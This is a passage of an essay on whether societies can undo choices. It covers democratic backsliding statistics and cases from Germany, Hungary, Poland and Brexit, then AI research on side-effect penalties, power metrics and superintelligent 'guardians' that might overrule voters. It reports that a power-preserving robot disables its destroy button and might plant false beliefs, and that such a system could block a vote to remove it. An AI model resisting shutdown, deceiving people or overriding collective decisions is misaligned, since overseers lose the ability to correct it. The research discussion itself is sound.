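The best statistics concern autocratization, political scientists' term for a substantial and lasting loss of democracy. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to rate things like election fairness and press freedom, and combines the ratings into an index from 0 to 1. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched this index from 1900 onward for declines of at least 0.10. They counted a decline as reversed if a recovery of at least 0.10 began within five years of the decline's end. They admit the five-year limit is arbitrary, but chose it because most countries hold an election within that time.

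The version published in 2025 found that 102 of 198 declines in democracy were reversed, or 52 per cent. In the last thirty years the share was 73 per cent. About nine in ten reversals returned the country to roughly its earlier level of democracy or above it. In the 2024 version, the democracy index fell for about three years on average, stayed low for two and a half, and then took almost four years to recover.

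These odds are better than many people would guess, but a country can return to its earlier level of democracy without becoming a democracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, report that 36 of the 68 countries that regained roughly their old level in the earlier data were undemocratic both before and after. The legal scholar Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, reports that 45 of the 102 reversals began in democracies. Democracy broke down completely in 39 of those 45 cases, and it later returned in 33 of the 39.

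That is 85 per cent, but it covers only countries that had already begun to recover, so it does not give the odds for a country whose democracy has just collapsed. V-Dem also found that 46 per cent of all declines that began in a democracy led to a breakdown followed by a recovery. The rest include countries that stopped the decline before democracy broke down and countries that stayed autocratic.

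The figures for recent decades also leave out ongoing declines. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s were reversed, but another 40 were unfinished at the end of 2022. If none of those 40 ever reversed, the recent share would be 37 per cent instead of 70. Long declines are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when researchers count them, so leaving out unfinished declines probably makes reversal look easier than it is.

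The five-year rule has the opposite effect. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983, but the gap between decline and recovery was six years, so it does not count as a reversal. Nord and her colleagues also treat Pinochet's Chile and Marcos's Philippines as lasting autocracies, although both countries later restored democracy. The 52 per cent figure is therefore too low as a measure of how often people ever escaped.

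Bianchi and colleagues looked only at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether each held its new level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, more than four-fifths did. Since then only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), whose reporter spoke to both teams, concludes that their findings conflict less than they seem to, because the other team measured whether countries recover and Bianchi's team measured whether the recovery lasts.

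If a country loses democracy, regains it and then loses some of it again, neither the first loss nor the recovery was final, so the relapse does not prove that the country can't recover again. But its people may have to struggle to restore democracy several times, and Bianchi and colleagues suspect that each cycle makes the next recovery less likely.

The count gives little information about who did the reversing, which is a bigger problem for the sceptic. Many of the reversals in the 1940s happened in countries that Nazi Germany or its allies had occupied. Danes, for example, had not voted for the occupation and could not have ended it alone. Nord and her colleagues say they cannot document the link between decline and recovery in every case, so they rely mainly on timing. Finding out whether a society undid its own choice requires looking at particular countries.

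### Germany after the Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The 81 Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall, so this was not an honest vote like the ones imagined earlier.

On paper the act was temporary, due to expire on 1 April 1937 or sooner if a different government took office. But the means to reconsider it disappeared long before then. By mid-July 1933 the Nazi Party was the only legal party. President Hindenburg, who could still have dismissed Hitler, died in August 1934, and soldiers then swore an oath to Hitler personally. The deputies who renewed the act in 1937 were Nazis and a few of their guests.

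Some army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed. The Allies repealed the Enabling Act of 1933 in September 1945, after a war that had killed about five million German soldiers and tens of millions of other people. West Germans freely elected a parliament in 1949, but East Germans could not do so until March 1990, fifty-seven years after the act passed.

The people bound by the act never undid it, and after the first few months they had almost no means of doing so. It was therefore foreclosing for them, even though Hitler's government lasted only twelve years. Anyone counting only outcomes would still record the choice as undone, at least in the west. Loewenstein wanted democracies to use force early to prevent this kind of foreclosure, while Kelsen was prepared to risk it. The case also weakens the sceptic's use of the statistics, because a reversal that takes a world war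 is poor evidence that a society could change course.

### Hungary's two-thirds majorities

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution. It also put more subjects under "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, and gave loyal officials terms of up to twelve years.

Scheppele explains that under these rules a council of three people, all appointed under Orbán, could veto the national budget. If no budget was in place by 31 March, the president, another Orbán ally, could dissolve parliament. A new government elected in April might therefore lose power the following spring.

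Even so, Hungarians could vote, and officials counted the votes. On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that 54 per cent of the vote gave Tisza about 70 per cent of the seats. Four years earlier the same share of the vote had given Fidesz 68 per cent. The electoral system heavily rewards the winner, and Fidesz had presumably expected to keep winning.

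Without that reward, the election would have changed much less. A two-thirds majority requires 133 of the 199 seats, and Tisza won about 141. If seats had been proportional to votes, it would have won about 107, enough to govern but not to amend the constitution or any cardinal law.

Scheppele, writing shortly after the election, expected the president and the Constitutional Court to stall the most important reforms, but they did so only briefly. In July parliament adopted the 17th Amendment to the constitution. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, calls it the most comprehensive constitutional change since 2011. The amendment ended the president's term, abolished the budget veto and moved public finances, state property and sales of farmland back into ordinary law. It also restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed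 four of the fifteen, including the court's president.

President Tamás Sulyok signed the amendment that removed him, saying he had no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). On 11 August parliament elected András Baka in his place with 140 votes. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that Baka had headed the Supreme Court until reforms under Orbán cut his term short in 2011.

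Most of the means Hungarians had to reconsider their choice had survived in some form. Orbán conceded quickly, and many state employees offered their loyalty to the new government. Some leaked scans of documents that Orbán's people had ordered them to shred. The free flow of information had suffered most, since Orbán's allies controlled about 80 per cent of the media. The European Union also helped by withholding more than €16 billion until Hungary reformed its courts and fought corruption.

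Sixteen years passed before Hungarians could start undoing what Fidesz had done, and Magyar's new government inherited run-down hospitals and a large budget deficit. Reversal is also difficult in a way that is harder to measure, because Magyar has to repair the damage quickly, prevent a populist comeback and respect constitutional norms all at once (Social Europe, *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, 2026).

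Critics think the government has neglected the last of these. Human Rights Watch objected in June that the planned removals lacked due process (*Hungary*, 2026). In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at a human rights group called the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, agree that Sulyok's conduct could justify his removal. But they complain that the government gave the public only five days to comment and hardly explained the decision. They object most to a new rule that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, because it affects the opposition far more than Tisza.

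A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law, defends the amendment as exceptional and temporary. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, is due to discuss the president's removal on 11 and 12 December and will also answer questions from Magyar's government.

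The critics' point concerns future governments as well as fairness to one president. Fixed terms protected Orbán's loyalists, but they also protect honest judges from an angry majority, and the next party with two-thirds of the seats can cite this precedent. By undoing Fidesz's choices, Tisza may have weakened some of the protections Hungarians would need against another party like Fidesz. Tisza has also accepted some new limits on itself. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws in full, and its judges now elect their own president.

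Hungary is the sceptic's best case, since it undid sixteen years of deliberate entrenchment within about a hundred days. However, it could do so because one party won the seats it needed, with only eight to spare.

### Poland without a supermajority

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023, half as long as Fidesz, and never gained as much control. Its opponents won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house in October 2023. That was enough to form a government under Donald Tusk but not to override a presidential veto, which takes 276 votes.

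President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his powers to obstruct two bills that Tusk's coalition passed to reform the Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal, which PiS had filled with its supporters, helped him. Tusk's side then lost the 2025 presidential election by less than two percentage points to a candidate PiS supported. Scheppele also blames the Venice Commission for rejecting the government's first plans for the courts on overly formal grounds, and found only modest gains well into the government's four-year term.

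Another difficulty is that around 3,000 judges owe their posts or promotions to a judicial council that PiS brought under political control in 2018. These judges have since ruled on divorces, inheritances and prison sentences. If parliament declared all their appointments void, many people would reasonably doubt whether their divorces were still valid. The appointments become harder to undo each month as the judges issue more rulings.

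Bianchi and colleagues describe a general dilemma for reformers. Those who follow the rules leave the old government's appointees able to block them, and those who break the rules weaken the respect for law they want to restore. Tusk has mostly faced the first problem. Magyar largely avoided it because he could lawfully rewrite the rules.

None of this makes the PiS government's changes foreclosing. Poles can give reformers a larger majority or elect a president who will sign their bills, and newspapers and opposition parties operate freely. In Hungary, Fidesz had held power longer and entrenched itself more deeply, yet Magyar changed more in a hundred days than Tusk had in over two years. In these two countries at least, the speed of reversal depended less on how much the old government had captured than on whether the new majority was large enough to change its rules.

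### Brexit and the bullet

British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016 by 52 per cent to 48. Under Article 50 of the EU's treaty, a country's membership ends two years after it gives notice that it is leaving, unless everyone agrees on another date. The *Miller* case was about whether ministers could give this notice without an act of Parliament. David Pannick, the barrister for the campaigner Gina Miller, compared giving notice to firing a bullet that would hit its target whatever Parliament did afterwards.

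The government's lawyers accepted that no one could withdraw the Article 50 notice. In January 2017 the Supreme Court therefore decided the case on that assumption, without ruling on whether it was correct. John Kerr, a former diplomat who had helped to draft the article, had already said publicly that a country could change its mind after giving notice.

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed Kerr's view in *Wightman* in December 2018, holding that Britain could withdraw its notice without the other members' consent and keep its existing terms, as long as it had not left. Legally, reversal would have required an act of Parliament and a letter, though politicians would also have had to answer to people who had voted to leave. In 2019, about six million people signed a petition asking the government to keep Britain in the EU.

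Brexit became much harder to reverse when Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, a date everyone knew in advance. To return, Britain would have to apply as a new member, and every existing member would have to agree. It would have no right to its old discount on budget payments or its exemption from adopting the euro.

Brexit was never foreclosing by the democratic theorists' test, because Britain kept all the means to reconsider it. The result is less clear by Andrae's test. For several years, polls have found that more Britons think leaving was a mistake than think it was right. If most of them would rejoin on the old terms but are put off by the new ones, or by the prospect of another long national quarrel, Brexit is close to being irreversible in practice.

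The Enabling Act had an expiry date but turned out to be irreversible for the people who lived under it. Britain could have withdrawn its Article 50 notice at any time for almost three years, although the lawyers shared the assumption that it was irrevocable. Someone who relied only on the legal documents and that assumption would have misjudged both cases.

### What the record cannot show

Within a single country, governments that look permanent often fall, so people should be slow to call a bad law or a captured court the end of self-government. But the fall of these governments usually depended on conditions that may not last.

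Outside powers were one of them. The Allies ended Nazi rule, and the European Union put financial pressure on Orbán. Scheppele thinks the clearest examples of lasting recovery came after the total defeat of Germany and its partners in the Second World War and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. But Nord and her colleagues suggest that reversals were less common during the Cold War partly because foreign governments supported autocrats. A world government would have no outside powers to oppose or support it.

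Rulers also die, and even a chosen successor may want something else, as happened in Spain after Franco.

Officials can also refuse to obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. A month later Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a border crossing in Berlin, opened the gate to a crowd without an order to do so. If an AI system reliably enforced a ruler's commands, no one would be in a position to do what Jäger did.

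A simple calculation shows how much could depend on these conditions. Suppose a regime faces three independent risks, each with a one in five chance of occurring in any decade: falling to an outside power, failing to survive a change of ruler, and losing its officials' obedience.

| Dangers the regime still faces | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Outside powers, change of ruler, disobedience | 51% | 3.5% |
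| Change of ruler, disobedience | 64% | 11% |
| Change of ruler only | 80% | 33% |
| None of these | 100% | 100% |

A historian who had studied only regimes of the first kind would correctly conclude that nearly all of them fall within fifty years, but that conclusion would be badly wrong for the last regime in the table. The figures are invented, and a real regime without these dangers could still fail, for instance if its AI systems malfunctioned or its leaders quarrelled. In practice the dangers also strengthen one another, since officials are more likely to desert a ruler who is dying or losing a war, so removing one danger could weaken the others.

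The statistics also leave out some of the countries that matter most to this dispute. Nord and her colleagues explain that a state such as North Korea cannot appear among the reversals because it never had enough democracy to lose. Yet one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a war, a famine and the deaths of two leaders, and it may be the closest thing today to a government that its people cannot remove.

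The index measures elections and political freedoms, so these figures are also no basis for estimating how often societies recover lost skills or species. Many of the declines began with coups or invasions, so they were not collective choices.

The worst case, a decision that killed everyone, could not appear in any historical record because no one would be left to record it. Anyone looking back will always find that humanity survived its past choices, whether those choices were safe or humanity was lucky.

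## Whether the distinction can be written down for a machine

An option-preserving superintelligence would have to classify a choice in advance, whereas a historian can wait to see whether a country recovers from it. The system's designers would therefore need a definition exact enough to compute. Computer scientists have worked on a small version of this problem for more than a decade, mostly with programs that push boxes and avoid vases on small boards. They now have several formulas for how much an action closes off. Each formula gives a definite answer once someone supplies its inputs, but many of the disagreements between the views are about those inputs.

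### Counting the steps back

The research started from the problem of side effects. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and its training gives it no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out. If it earns points only for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands in the way, it will break the vase. Designers can't list in advance everything an agent should avoid damaging, so they looked for a general penalty for closing off possibilities.

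*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) bases its penalty on how many steps it takes to get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of a state is a discount factor, at most 1, raised to that number of steps. A state ten steps away scores about 0.35 if the factor is 0.9, and about 0.90 if it is 0.99. A state the agent can never reach scores 0.

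With a discount factor of exactly 1, every reachable state scores 1 however far away it is, so only strict irreversibility counts. With a lower factor, the score falls with distance, and a distant state scores closer to an unreachable one. At 0.9, a state fifty steps away scores about 0.005. The discount factor therefore determines how much the measure distinguishes choices that are costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any particular value.

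Earlier methods had penalised an agent for losing its way back to the starting state. Any irreversible act then brought the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and her colleagues replaced this with relative reachability, which compares the present situation with a baseline:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(reachability of *s* from the baseline − reachability of *s* from now, 0)

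A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero, so gains don't cancel losses.

Vote A, to dismantle the nuclear power stations, can be modelled with three states: stations running, switched off and dismantled. Suppose switching the stations off takes a year, dismantling them takes another, and building new ones takes ten. The baseline is a country that leaves its stations running. With a factor of 0.9 per year, the "running" state scores 1 from the baseline but only 0.35 after dismantling, a loss of 0.65. The "switched off" state falls from 0.9 to 0.31, a loss of 0.59. The "dismantled" state becomes easier to reach, so its loss counts as zero. The average loss is (0.65 + 0.59 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.41.

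| Discount factor | Penalty if new stations take ten years | Penalty if nobody can ever build new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

At 0.9, dismantling stations that the country can replace is about two-thirds as bad as dismantling irreplaceable ones. At 0.99 it is about a tenth as bad, and at 1 it does no harm.

The agent subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a scaling factor, from its reward. This discourages irreversible actions without forbidding them, which matters because some worthwhile tasks, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, are irreversible. With a suitable scaling factor, the agent will still break the eggs but will walk around the vase to avoid breaking it.

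### The sushi and the baseline

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the discount factor. One test board represents a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi.

An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. With this baseline, the relative reachability penalty rises when the customer eats the sushi, because eating is irreversible and puts every state with an intact dish out of reach. Agents trained this way learned to take the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the undesired behaviour and 1 is the best possible. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to interfere and usually didn't.

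Eating the sushi destroys it, so the agent preserved the dish by taking away the customer's option to eat it. An option-preserving superintelligence could make the same mistake with a whole society. If it compared the world with how it was on the day it was switched on, it would have a similar reason to stop a country from becoming independent or a couple from having a child.

Krakovna and her colleagues removed the problem by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal no longer added to the penalty. Agents with this baseline left the dish alone.

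They tested two versions of the baseline. One compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. On another board, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so keeping it intact counts as a continuing departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A superintelligence with this baseline might rescue the archive in Vote C and then burn it.

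The other version, the stepwise baseline, compares the future that follows the agent's latest action with the one that would follow if the agent skipped only that action, so harm that appears a few steps later still counts. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase.

But "doing nothing" can be hard to define. Krakovna and her colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with a cup of coffee in the car. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee while driving. A superintelligence that ran a country's hospitals and power grid would constantly be in this position, since most of the harm it could do would be smaller than the harm of suddenly stopping.

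These baselines also give the machine no reason to object to Vote B, the indefinite suspension of elections. If the majority would pass it whatever the machine did, elections end in the baseline too, so the machine is not penalized for standing by. That is reasonable for a formula meant to measure an agent's own side effects, and it could discourage a superintelligence from foreclosing choices itself. To judge what voters do, designers would need a different baseline, such as the world in which the vote fails. But that would bring back the sushi problem, because every successful vote would count as a departure from the baseline, including votes that merely use an option.

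### From the machine's options to people's

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each extra goal is to be in one particular state. The extra goals don't have to resemble anything the designers want. In small test worlds, five random goals were enough to make an agent cautious, apparently because an action that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others.

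This penalty counts gains as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding it. But both methods measure what the agent can achieve, so they could miss a case where the agent keeps all its own options while people lose theirs.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measured in bits the goals open to each person. The machine squares the probability that the person would attain each goal, adds up the squares and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Squaring favours reliable options over a long list of doubtful ones. Someone with four goals, each with an even chance of success, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, the same as someone with only one goal that is certain to succeed.

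A test of this idea used a board where a locked door stood between a person and most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it didn't know where the person wanted to go. It received no separate reward for any of these steps.

In their 2026 successor paper, Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms. They also prove that when a person gives a command that can't be taken back, the robot may ask whether they mean it, because people make mistakes and waiting leaves them in control for longer. It eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could never attain that goal. If people err 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay carries a 1 per cent penalty, the robot's best policy is to ask for confirmation once. A constitution that requires two votes for a major change works similarly, but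 the proof covers only one person choosing for themselves, not a majority choosing for everyone.

A more troubling result is that if the robot has both a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button. By its own measure this protects people, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. A superintelligence with this objective might therefore treat a vote to get rid of it as a foreclosing choice and prevent the vote. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. Democratic theorists would object strongly, since people need accurate information to reconsider a choice.

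### Which states count, and for how much

All these measures need a list of states or goals. The example for Vote A had one state for running stations, so new stations counted as a complete return. If the list instead has separate states for old stations running, old stations switched off, dismantled stations and new stations running, the first two become unreachable because nobody can bring back the original stations. The penalty then rises from 0 to 0.5, even with a discount factor of 1. The programmer who draws up the list therefore decides whether undoing a choice means getting back the same thing or something just as good.

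The states also need weights. Krakovna and her colleagues average over all states equally, while noting that people value some much more than others. Equal weights can penalise a trivial loss more than a serious one. For example, a model might have 2,000 states that differ only in whether a country has elections and which of 1,000 colours it paints its town halls. Permanently losing elections would make 1,000 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5 when the discount factor is 1, while permanently losing 600 of the colours would make 1,200 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.6.

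They suggest learning the weights from human feedback. That seems sensible for vases, where most people would agree. It is less helpful for Vote B, because a majority that has just decided to suspend elections may give elections a low weight.

Comparing whole sets of possible futures avoids the need for weights. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, treats one situation as giving a person at least as much power as another if it leaves open every future that the other does. This ranking needs no judgement about which futures matter, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can travel freely. Turning such a comparison into a single number requires another input, such as a utility function.

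The ranking handles some of the votes better than expected. If a country rejects Vote B or Vote D, it can hold the same vote next year, but it cannot undo a yes. If the delay does no harm, a no leaves open every future that a yes does, and more. However, the same reasoning applies to demolishing an old bus shelter that nobody has photographed. Without weights, the comparison shows that something is lost but not whether the loss matters.

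Reachability also counts only the time a return takes, which leaves out most of what makes a choice costly to reverse, namely what people must give up along the way. An uprising that restores elections in a week and kills thousands would score better than a peaceful campaign that takes ten years. Krakovna and her colleagues recognise this gap and propose adding a term for other costs, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh deaths against weeks of delay.

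Heitzig and Potham face a related choice when they combine the power of different people. Their formula includes a number, ξ, that sets how strongly it protects whoever has the least power. If ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but large enough gains to two other people can. To prevent gains to a million others who start with the same amount of power from making up for that loss, ξ has to be about 20. A programmer could settle this by setting ξ, without the public argument that would precede a constitutional clause on individual rights.

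### Whose steps

The penalty also depends on whose steps back count. Take a model of Vote B with two states, elections and no elections, and a discount factor of 0.9. If the government's steps count, the penalty is 0.05, because the government can restore elections in one step. If only the voters' steps count and they have no way back, the penalty is 0.5. Both calculations are correct, because the formula doesn't specify whose steps to count.

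An assistant that counts the steps open to one person may reduce those open to another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated person on small boards shared with a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred its user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In other cases, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because its user did not need that square.

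Reachability can miss such losses, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander's actions no longer affect whether it comes about. When Yang and her colleagues told the assistant to increase both people's influence equally, the bystander gained in about half the layouts where the original assistant had done harm. But the user did worse, and the researchers note there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

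Proposed measures also differ on whether to count the machine's help. Heitzig and Potham estimate what people can attain given how the machine is likely to act, so a machine that reliably supplies a skill adds to people's power. Oberman counts only what a person could guarantee even if the machine chose its advice to do as much harm as possible, and compares this to Pettit's idea of freedom from domination. After Vote C, a country that depends on a generous superintelligence for the lost skill would have kept its option by Heitzig and Potham's measure but not by Oberman's.

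### Labels for software that acts

These questions matter in practice now that AI agents edit files, send messages and make bookings for their users. Developers try to catch actions that cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on such agents, classifies an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive", which groups actions that are too costly to reverse with those that are impossible to reverse.

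Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that makes the distinction with a threshold. A human expert gives each way of undoing an action a score between 0 and 1, deducting for losses such as cancellation fees. A series of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and the program blocks anything below 0.8. If the expert deducts 0.15 for a booking's cancellation fee, the booking can go ahead, but if they deduct 0.25, the program blocks it. In simulated customer service, the program improved average results in only eight of eighteen combinations of AI model and type of business, and the stronger models often did worse with it. These results measure completed tasks, not the harm the program prevented.

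Other researchers have tried to estimate reversibility from data instead of asking experts. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an agent that estimates from experience how reversible each change is and avoids the less reversible ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions later work that estimates reversibility from the order in which observations occur. This makes sense for a vase, since broken vases are rarely seen becoming whole again. But a system that learned only from what usually happens would also class the abolition of slavery as irreversible, because it is rarely reversed, even though it could be.

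In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. An action counts as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it without anyone else's permission, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI system's help, only 75 of the ratings matched. Some of the differences were about who could carry out the recovery and whether it mattered that outsiders might have noticed the change. The review was not an independent test of accuracy. Even so, programmers can test a software tool by running it repeatedly, which nobody can do with a constitution.

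Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's work. A merging program could keep both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Poland's government has a similar problem with its disputed judges, because other people now rely on their rulings.

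## When a superintelligence should step in

Even if designers settled all these inputs and a superintelligence could estimate fairly well how likely a vote was to foreclose later choices, it would still need a rule for when to overrule the voters. Several writers have imagined a guardian system that lets people choose and steps in only to prevent a lasting loss.

### Proposals for a limited guardian

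*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a superintelligence that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One stated aim is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

The essay begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Fred would readily agree to box B once someone explained. Other extrapolations of a person's volition go so far that the person would find the result incomprehensible.

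The system acts only where humanity's extrapolated wishes largely agree. It weighs wishes by strength and clarity, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people may outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Where nobody can predict what people will decide, the system leaves their options open and waits. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

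Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for the system to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

This principle suits a guardian against irreparable destruction, but it works less well for votes, where stopping one outcome, such as Norway's independence, often means imposing the other. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky stops treating these rules as a fixed part of the starting design, because a rule that requires wide agreement is very hard to remove by wide agreement. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, offers the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they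 can give an AI complicated goals.

Other sketches give the guardian a narrower job. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a "gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as needed to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Rost examines a system whose constitution confines it to one domain, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost does not recommend building it, and doubts that people could hold it to these limits.

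### What OpenAI tells its models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

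Yudkowsky gives weight to predictions of what people will eventually decide: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". OpenAI comes close to rejecting this approach in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. Mowshowitz also reports a new section that requires models to support correction and shutdown.

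The guidance on irreversible acts mostly concerns everyday work. The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), calls for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also tells models to do nothing when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. According to Mowshowitz, users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, though the practical difference may be small.

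OpenAI has also committed to not letting anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes, and the revision left that commitment unchanged. A model that followed it should refuse to help a government carry out Vote B, the indefinite suspension of elections, but would not stop the country from holding the vote. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. That is sensible for an assistant, but it may be too little for a system that alone could prevent a permanent dictatorship.

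### Two ways to be wrong

A guardian can err by blocking a choice that people could have undone, or by permitting one that they could not undo. The second error seems worse as long as people can hold a wrongly blocked vote again, which they can do only if the guardian admits its mistakes or they can overrule it.

Wrongful blocking is also harder to discover. Everyone learns that a choice was reversible when the guardian permits the vote and a later parliament reverses the result, but nobody finds out if the guardian blocks the vote. The guardian could therefore be wrong nine times out of ten when it blocks and still appear to have prevented many disasters.

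A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a choice is foreclosing, *L* the loss if it is, and *H* the harm of blocking it if it is not. The guardian should block the choice if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

For example, suppose the loss (*L*) is 1,000 units and the harm of wrongful blocking (*H*) is 200. If the probability of foreclosure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 100 and the expected harm of blocking is 180, so the guardian should stay out. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 200 and the expected harm of blocking is 160, so the guardian should block the choice. The break-even probability is *H* ÷ (*L* + *H*), which is one in six here.

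The rule assumes that a correct block does no harm. Walzer would object, because he thinks that a people has a right to act wrongly. If overruling voters does a harm of 100 even when the guardian is right, the break-even probability rises from about 17 per cent to 25 per cent.

### When the loss has no limit

The larger the loss, the lower the probability needed to justify blocking. If the loss is a million instead of a thousand, a probability of one in 5,000 is enough. For people who regard human extinction or permanent tyranny as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would be enough. The guardian would then have to block even a new bus timetable, because there is presumably some minute chance that it will set off a chain of events that ends in permanent tyranny.

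Blocking the timetable would not be safe either, because it also has a tiny chance of ending in dictatorship, perhaps through angry passengers turning to an extremist party. With infinite losses on both sides, the rule can't be used to choose between blocking the timetable and allowing it.

Setting a minimum probability would fix this. If the guardian ignored any chance below 1 per cent, it would leave timetables alone, and nobody could get it to act merely by inventing a horrifying enough story. Designers could get the same effect by capping the weight given to any loss at 99 times the harm of wrongful blocking, which would keep the break-even probability from falling below 1 per cent.

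But a guardian with this minimum would also ignore a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction, which few people would want. The minimum makes more sense if it depends on what the guardian proposes to do. A 0.9 per cent chance may be too low to justify overruling a country, but it is more than enough to justify warning everyone.

### Milder ways to step in

Informing people is the mildest response, because they can ignore what they hear. But it can't be undone, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade people of almost anything. Requiring the superintelligence to publish one statement for everybody, and to include the best case for the proposal, would help.

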